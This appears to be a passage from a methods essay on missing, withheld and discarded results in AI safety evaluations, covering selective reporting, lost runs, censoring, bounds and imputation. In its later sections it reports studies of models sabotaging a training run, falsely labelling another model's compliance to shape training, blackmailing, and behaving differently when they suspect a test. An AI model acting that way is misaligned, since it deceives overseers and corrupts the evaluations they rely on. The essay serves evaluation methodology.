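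Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 release reports on seven topics, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Only 8% of the reports said anything about the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on other topics changed over time:

| Models released in | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
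|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Environmental reporting clearly declined. Reporting on bias fell and then partly recovered, but each quarter covers different companies, so comparisons within a company are more informative. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for the latest release in the study.

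Outside researchers averaged 2.64 on the same scale, against 0.77 for developers. Selection probably explains part of that gap, because Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic. A study that never tested for bias would not have lowered the outsiders' average on bias.

Evaluations cover some users much less well than others. *RedVox* (2026) reviewed 38 models that respond to speech and found documented safety tests for 11. Nearly all of these tests were in English only, and the broadest covered eight languages. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly study American models, followed by Chinese ones, so less prominent models can lack both internal and outside testing. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on models with publicly downloadable weights included a third-party evaluation.

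A published result may also describe a different model from the one people use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that seven of nine companies published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one tested. If a model has been updated, results for the new version may be missing even though the system card looks complete.

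### Does a missing result mean a bad result?

A company with a good safety result has an obvious reason to publish it, so silence is somewhat suspicious. How suspicious depends on how often companies withhold good results too. Suppose 100 models take a safety test and 30 do badly. Developers publish 60% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones:

| | Good results | Bad results | Share that are bad |
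|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 42 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Unpublished | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 30% |

The published results make the models look much safer than they are. But more than half of the unpublished results are good, so a reader who assumed that a given missing result was bad would usually be wrong.

Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with people at model developers, and the answers support both kinds of explanation. One interviewee said companies avoid environmental reporting because they "don't want to make themselves look bad", and another said their company downplays bias because of the political climate. Others described shortages of staff and reliable tests, especially for privacy and working conditions.

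Cost is a convincing explanation when a small developer omits an expensive test. It is less convincing when a large company stops reporting something it used to report, as happened with environmental impact. Even then, the company may have stopped measuring it rather than hidden a bad result.

Developers can have good security reasons to withhold the details of a test for biological weapons, since the details could help an attacker, but they rarely need to hide that the test took place. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests varied widely. Some reports left out harmless facts, such as the number of questions in a benchmark, which anyone could look up in the benchmark's original paper.

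Companies also cite trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. A source told Reuters that information the companies consider secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Under a proposal discussed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a developer could invoke an exit clause so that the report says only that the review took place. If developers used such clauses mainly after bad reviews, the full reports would be missing not at random. Four companies accepted other terms for METR's Frontier Risk Report, giving METR nonpublic information without requiring approval of the text.

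Developers may have good reasons to discontinue a test, such as every recent model passing it. They should then say so, ideally before testing the next model. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that companies had removed or weakened testing commitments, some without announcement. For instance, OpenAI weakened a commitment to give outside researchers and governments access to new models for testing.

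If companies hid bad scores, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they report than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant sign of this, which is some evidence against widespread concealment. But it counted a benchmark as reported if any leading company had ever published a score on it, so a benchmark could count as reported even if a particular company had hidden its own score. The comparison also concerns capabilities, and companies may have different reasons for withholding safety results.

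Outsiders can settle some cases, ideally a random sample of them, by running the missing tests themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Such protection would not help with tests that require access to internal data or to a model without its safeguards.

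### Registering tests before running them

Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, and AI developers could do the same with safety tests. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the procedure for natural language processing research. Researchers file their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public website that records the date, and later report any departures from the plan.

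A register would reveal how many results are missing. In the example above, a reader who sees only the 48 published results might not know that the other 52 exist. With a register of all 100 tests, the reader could calculate that between 6% and 58% of the models did badly. This wide range would show that the published rate of 12.5% is not reliable. The reader could also ask each company about specific tests, and a regulator could require answers.

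Registration works best when nobody can know the results in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its datasets, 11 model configurations and rules for excluding data on March 25, 2026, and committed to testing every suitable model that four companies released afterwards. Six models qualified. An independent safety evaluator could make the same commitment for each company's next release.

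A developer can cheat more easily, because it can run a test privately and register it only if the result is good. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested beforehand, but the template relies on their honesty. An auditor could check these disclosures against the developer's computing records.

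Registration also suits some tests better than others. A developer can specify a fixed set of questions in advance, but not every line of attack that a creative tester might try. For sensitive tests, the developer could file the full plan with a regulator and publish only the date and general subject. A registration system would still have to be built; *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions one for AI evaluations, PREP-Eval, as not yet implemented.

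Chatbot Arena is in a better position because every private test on the site passes through its servers. It could publish the number of variants tested for each released model without revealing their names or scores, and analysts could then estimate the bias from choosing the best one.

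## Evaluation runs that are lost or removed

Even when a company publishes its results, some runs may be missing. Runs can crash or run out of time before anyone scores them, and evaluators remove others on purpose. Unlike an incident database, an evaluation starts from a list of planned runs, so the evaluator knows how many are missing and can calculate how much they could change the results.

### Small gaps that cluster

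*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) measured how often 18 language models write stiff, repetitive prose. Each model was meant to answer each of 112 writing tasks ten times, for a total of 20,160 answers. Only 232 (1.15%) are missing, but all of them are from three models. GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat answers, including every answer to six of the 27 chat tasks.

The answers almost certainly did not go missing independently of one another. Of the 2,016 combinations of model and task, 21 are missing all ten answers, which accounts for 210 of the 232 missing answers. If each answer had an independent 1.15% chance of going missing, a model would almost never lose all ten for one task. Something about those tasks, or about when the researchers sent the requests, probably caused most of the losses. The researchers plan to log failed calls in future.

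When Roongta and colleagues rescored the models using only the tasks that all 18 had completed, seven models changed rank. None moved outside its published range of plausible ranks, and the best and worst models stayed the same. This method scores every model on the same tasks, but it discards the tasks on which Luna's answers are missing. If Luna would have done badly on those tasks, the comparison would not show it.

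Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found incomplete results for 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. The gaps did not appear related to a model's size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns dropped those models. A check like this can miss a pattern, because the missing scores themselves could be unusually low. Dropping the models was reasonable mainly because they made up only 4% of the total, so their results could change the share of models that fail a given test by at most four percentage points.

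In one part of *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026), server errors left 271 of 2,982 questions (9.1%) without an answer. The same model answered all 2,982 questions under another condition, so the lost questions can be compared with the rest. Under that condition, it got 38.4% of the 271 right and 39.5% of the others. Allowing for chance, its accuracy on the lost questions could have been anywhere from about seven points lower to five points higher than on the rest. Because so few questions were lost, even a seven-point gap would change the overall result by less than one point.

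The cause of the errors can also help show whether losing runs biases the results. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 runs testing whether models take actions that people would disapprove of. About 6% of runs failed. More than 95% of the error messages came from problems with outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch an access key, and these errors occurred in bursts during which every new run failed. Most of these runs probably failed before the model produced any output, so its behavior could not have caused the failures. The remaining errors affected about 0.3% of runs. Even if the model would have misbehaved in all of those, the overall rate of misbehavior would rise by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

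### Missing data or an outcome?

Whether a lost run counts as missing data depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how a model would have answered if the server had not crashed would treat the run as missing. A hospital choosing a diagnostic service would count the crash as a failure, because it cares whether it gets an answer at all.

| What happened | Question about the model | Question about the deployed service |
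|---|---|---|
| Server error | Missing data | Outcome |
| Provider's filter blocked the request | Missing data | Outcome |
| Model refused | Outcome | Outcome |
| Run reached a time or token limit | Partly known | Outcome, if users face the same limit |
| Task was faulty | No valid result | No valid result |

#### Server errors

*Morpheus.AI* (2026), which tests whether agents can build simulations of living tissue, treats server errors as missing data. If the infrastructure fails, the researchers rerun the task with an empty workspace and the full time allowance, but they count time-outs and failed simulations as results. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a climate-modeling test, instead pauses the agent's clock for certain outages, up to six hours in total.

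Järviniemi and colleagues point out that rerunning crashed runs can leave a bias even if errors occur at random. Suppose each request to a model has a 1% chance of crashing the run, and that runs take ten requests when the agent behaves well and 40 when it misbehaves. About 90% of the good runs finish but only 67% of the bad ones, so a true misbehavior rate of 10% appears as 7.6%. If the agent's behavior varies between attempts, rerunning each crashed run until it finishes still gives 7.6%, because bad attempts remain more likely to crash. Inverse-probability weighting recovers the 10% by giving each finished short run a weight of about 1.1 and each finished long run a weight of about 1.5.

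#### Filters and provider limits

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, scores failed responses as zero. In one set of runs, safety guardrails caused 47 failures by Claude Fable 5. Zero accurately reflects the experience of a student who wanted help with a text and got none, but it understates the model's knowledge of literature. A filter that blocks dangerous answers in a safety test is working as intended, but it can make the unfiltered model look safer than it is because researchers don't see its worst answers.

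Providers' limits on input size can remove the hardest cases from an evaluation. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on hospital cases with a median of 92 images each. Claude models accepted at most 100 images, so they answered only 65–66% of the cases, while Gemini models answered 99–100%. The researchers scored each model on the cases it had answered, which favors Claude if cases with more images are harder to diagnose. Weighting the answered cases cannot correct this bias, because the cap removed every case with more than 100 images. A fairer comparison would use only the cases that all the models answered. A hospital, however, should count the cases a model could not answer as failures.

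#### Refusals

A refusal is something the model did, so it is an outcome for both questions, but evaluators disagree about how to score it. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal as wrong, so models cannot raise their scores by skipping hard questions. This rule also penalizes some sensible refusals. When the researchers removed the images from questions, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes declined to answer and explained that the figure was missing.

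*Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops refusals and incoherent answers before calculating how often a model gives misaligned answers. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 requests and 50 of its answers are misaligned. Its successor refuses 600 of the same requests and gives 40 misaligned answers. The reported rate doubles from 5% to 10%, although users would see fewer misaligned answers. Evaluators who leave out refusals should therefore publish the refusal rate next to the misalignment rate.

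### Runs that reach a limit

When a run reaches its time limit, the evaluator at least knows that the agent had not succeeded, or had not misbehaved, by then. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines the recorded time as the earlier of T, when the event would happen, and C, when the run must stop.

The *Kaplan–Meier* method uses each run for as long as the evaluator observed it. It multiplies the shares of runs that get through each period:

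share with no event = product over periods of (1 − events ÷ runs still under observation)

Suppose 100 agents each look after a simulated server, and an evaluator records when each first breaks a rule. Ten do so in the first hour. The evaluator then shuts down 45 of the remaining 90 to save money, and nine of the 45 still running break a rule in the second hour. The two-hour rate of rule-breaking is 19% if the stopped agents are counted as never breaking a rule, and 35% if they are dropped. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the share of agents that get through the first hour without breaking a rule (90%) by the share of those still running that get through the second (80%), which gives 72%, or a rule-breaking rate of 28%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method for agents that reach a 20-step limit.

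The calculation assumes that the evaluator did not stop agents based on how they were doing. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore treats runs that reach a preset number of steps as censored. It excludes runs that end because software cannot read the model's output, and reports them separately, because these formatting errors may be related to how the run would have ended.

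Even a preset token limit can hide misbehavior. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its instructions, and told them that the labels would affect training. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a false label to protect a refusal it considered right in 50% of calls. Some calls had run out of tokens while the model was still deliberating, so the researchers raised the limit to 32,000. The rate rose to 74.4%, which means the shorter limit had hidden about a third of these cases.

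An evaluator can avoid assumptions about unfinished runs by measuring success within a set limit. *CheckerBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports success within 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. It keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator and counts unfinished ones as unsuccessful. The results show how often an agent succeeds within 50 minutes, but not how often it would with more time. If few runs reach the limit, the treatment of unfinished runs hardly matters. In *Morpheus.AI*, only four of GPT-6.1 Sol's 225 runs reached it.

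### The lowest and highest possible rates

An analyst who knows nothing about the missing runs can still limit the damage by considering the two extremes. Either none of them would have failed, or all of them would have. These *worst-case bounds* are closely associated with the economist Charles Manski:

lowest rate = recorded failures ÷ all runs

highest rate = (recorded failures + missing runs) ÷ all runs

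Of Luna's 270 workplace-chat runs, 77 are missing. SlopBench scores style and does not count failures, so this example uses an invented count of 19 failures among the 193 recorded runs. The recorded failure rate would then be 9.8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 7.0% (19 of 270), if none of the missing runs failed, to 35.6% (96 of 270), if they all did. The gap between these bounds always equals the missing share, here 28.5 percentage points. If the 270 runs are treated as a sample of everything Luna might write, chance variation widens the range to roughly 4% to 41%.

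The analyst can narrow the bounds by stating an assumption that readers can then accept or reject:

| Assumption about the 77 missing runs | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| They failed at least as often as the recorded runs | 9.8% | 35.6% |
| They failed between half and twice as often as the recorded runs | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| An outage removed 60 at random, and nothing is known about the other 17 | 9.0% | 17.1% |

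The last assumption is the easiest to check, because an error log would show whether there was an outage. The third gives the narrowest range, but only the analyst's judgment supports it.

An analyst can avoid assuming a failure rate for the missing runs by calculating how high it would have to be to change a conclusion. Readers can then judge how likely such a rate is. Suppose another model completed all 270 runs and failed 15% of them. Luna would be worse only if more than 28% of its missing runs had failed, nearly three times the recorded rate.

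In *OCTAVE* (2026), a test of AI-generated browser games, human annotators checked whether the games met 307 requirements and could not decide in 66 cases. The games met 183 of the other 241, or 75.9%, but the share for all 307 could be from 59.6% to 81.1%, depending on how many of the undecided ones they met. Undecided cases were more common among hidden requirements, which the games met less often than public ones. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 75.1%. The adjustment assumes that undecided cases resembled decided ones of the same type, but annotators may well struggle most with features that only partly work.

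### When to fill in missing results

*Multiple imputation*, which Rubin developed, fills each gap with several plausible values. The analyst first fits a model that predicts failure from known features of a run. They use it to draw a random result for every missing run, and repeat this several times to create several complete datasets. Each repetition also varies the predictions themselves, because the analyst cannot be sure of them. The estimate is the average across the datasets, and its uncertainty combines two sources:

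total variance = average variance within datasets + (1 + 1/m) × variance between datasets

Suppose Luna has 150 recorded runs on simple tasks, with nine failures, and 43 on complex tasks, with ten failures. Another 20 simple runs and 57 complex runs are missing. Imputing the missing results five times might add 8, 12, 15, 17 and 21 failures, giving overall failure rates between 10.0% and 14.8%, with an average of 12.4%. The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 2.0 if one set of imputed results were treated as real data.

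Imputing missing answers is justified when they are missing at random given the variables in the imputation model. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), models answered questionnaires and left between 14% and 35% of the answers blank. The researchers thought the gaps were most likely related to a question's position, because a model might run into memory or token limits partway through. Imputation would be reasonable if position and the recorded answers explained the gaps, but not if a filter had blocked the missing answers because they were dangerous.

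Imputation also needs similar runs to learn from. Luna has no answers for six chat tasks, so an analyst would have to rely on its results on other tasks and other models' results on those six. For a single failure rate with one or two known features, simple weighting gives nearly the same answer with less work. Imputation is more useful when there are many features, or when several analyses need the same complete dataset. The analyst can also use it for a sensitivity analysis. In the example, doubling the odds of failure for every missing run would raise the estimate from 12.4% to 15.8%.

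Filling each gap with a single value is simpler but can mislead. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, leaves out refusals, then checks its results by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to the same question. In a test for a rare failure, this check would count every missing run as having no failure, and so would always give the lowest possible failure rate. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) instead reuses a model's previous estimate when a request fails. The paper acknowledges that its checks cannot show what the failed requests would have produced had they succeeded.

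### Removing faulty tasks

Some tasks should be removed because they are faulty, for example a coding task that requires a tool that is not installed, or a task with a wrong answer key. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with a share of 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment. Removing flagged tasks changed model rankings and raised average scores on two agent benchmarks, by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

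The auditor missed some problems and probably flagged some sound tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. Human reviewers checked 11 of its findings on other tasks and fully confirmed eight. If the sound tasks it flags are hard, removing them makes models look better than they are.

Auditing only the tasks that a model failed also biases the measured failure rate. For example, a model might fail 20 of a benchmark's 80 sound tasks. It might also fail ten flawed tasks that reject correct answers and pass ten that accept wrong ones. The recorded failure rate would be 30%, while the rate on sound tasks would be 25%. An evaluator who examined only the failures would remove the ten tasks that reject correct answers but keep the ten that accept wrong ones, which would lower the rate to 22%. Auditors should therefore examine all tasks, preferably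 before seeing any results. In the survey of 168 benchmarks, the agent read the tasks without seeing any model's attempts.

Repairing a faulty task is better than deleting it. Wang and colleagues found that faults were more common in domains with complicated software environments or grading. Deleting faulty tasks may therefore remove many of a benchmark's most complex ones, and its failure rate would then be measured on simpler work.

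### Tests built from past failures

Developers often want a test that current models cannot pass, so they keep questions that models get wrong. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the creators of that exam rejected any question that a leading model could answer. This selection largely explains why GPT-4o scored only 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025.

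Selecting questions this way also raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model answers all of those correctly, along with 90% of the other 970. It is marked wrong on 97 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% of the candidates to 24% of the selected questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

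In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar filter to questions that are easy for people. They gave each initial question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that every model gets wrong 1% of the time has an 18% chance of passing this filter, while one that every model gets wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance. The test therefore overrepresents questions that models tend to get wrong.

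The best models now answer 96–98% of the benchmark's questions correctly on a single try. Their error rate of 2–4% is probably higher than it would be on equally simple everyday questions. This suits Kelly and colleagues' purpose of exposing unreliable performance, but the figure should not be used as a general failure rate. The developers could estimate a general rate by also testing a random sample of the questions they rejected, then weighting the results for accepted and rejected questions by the size of each group.

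A question can also pass such a filter because the model failed it by bad luck. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) avoids this by screening types of problem and then scoring models on new examples. It kept certain types only if Claude Sonnet 5 failed at least two of three trial versions. Those trial failures don't count towards Sonnet 5's score, but the test still concentrates on the types that it found hard.

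Questions that the screening models fail tend to be hard for other models too. In *ARCH-B* (2026), an architecture benchmark, models not used for screening scored 29% on questions that none of the four screening models had solved and 59% on questions that two had solved. The filter therefore lowers the scores of all models, not just those used for screening.

### Runs in which a model suspects a test

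Models sometimes write that they are probably being tested. They may then behave differently than in real use, so evaluators are tempted to discard those runs. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Lynch and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times through a scenario in which it could secretly sabotage a training run. In 12 runs, the model said it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Discarding those 12 runs would lower the sabotage rate only from 55% to 50%, and there are too few runs to show whether suspicion had any effect.

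Discarding runs in which the model shows suspicion can change the measured rate of misbehavior even if suspicion doesn't affect behavior, because some scenarios arouse more suspicion than others. Järviniemi and colleagues' classifier found at least some suspicion in 69% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs in a workplace-email scenario and 6% of its runs in a chip-buying scenario. The model misbehaved in about 6% of the email runs and 14% of the chip runs. With equal numbers of email and chip runs, the combined rate is about 10%. If suspicion had no effect on behavior, discarding the suspicious runs would still raise the combined rate to about 12%, because it would remove most of the email runs.

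A more serious difficulty is that nobody observes what the model would have done in the discarded runs if it had not suspected a test. Suppose it states a suspicion in 400 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 5% of the other 600:

| Why the model mentions a test | Misbehavior in the 400 runs | The same runs without suspicion | Rate with all runs | Rate after discarding | True rate without suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
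| The most tempting scenarios look staged, and it restrains itself | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 5% | 11% |
| It is being careful and would behave well anyway | 1% | 1% | 3.4% | 5% | 3.4% |
| It thinks nothing is real, so harm doesn't matter | 20% | 5% | 11% | 5% | 5% |

Discarding the 400 runs gives an estimate of 5% in all three rows, which is too low in the first, too high in the second and correct in the third. The evaluator cannot tell from the remaining 600 runs which row applies.

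Discarding runs in which a model says it suspects a test also misses suspicions it does not state. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in one scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that apparent suspicions in models other than Claude were false alarms or ambiguous, so the detector can also be wrong. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), people review the transcripts that a language model flags, which reduces false alarms but does not recover suspicions the language model missed.

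Evaluators should publish the misbehavior rate with and without the runs in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test. They can also rewrite the scenarios that cause the most suspicion and run them again. If suspicion falls and misbehavior rises, the original runs probably made the model look too safe.

### What an evaluator should log

The evaluator should log every planned run before it starts, with the model version, task, date and settings, so that even a run that crashes immediately appears in the log. When a run ends, the evaluator should record why it stopped, the original error message, the time and tokens it used, and whether the model had produced any output. These details would show whether an outage, a filter or the model's behavior caused the missing data. The evaluator should keep failed attempts in the log even if a later attempt succeeds, along with the number of retries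 and any partial transcript.

Evaluators should keep a similar record of removed runs and tasks, including who removed them, under what rule, and whether that person had already seen the results. They should keep the removed items and their scores so that others can recalculate the failure rate with them included. They should also write down the rules for refusals, time limits and suspicious runs before testing begins. Otherwise they could choose, even unintentionally, the rule that gives the result they prefer.

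Older logs may not record why a run ended, but an analyst can often infer the reason. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) lists several signs of a time-out, such as a running time within about 5% of the limit or a final message in which the agent announces a step it never takes. A run can show these signs and also contain a wrong answer, so the log should allow more than one cause to be recorded.
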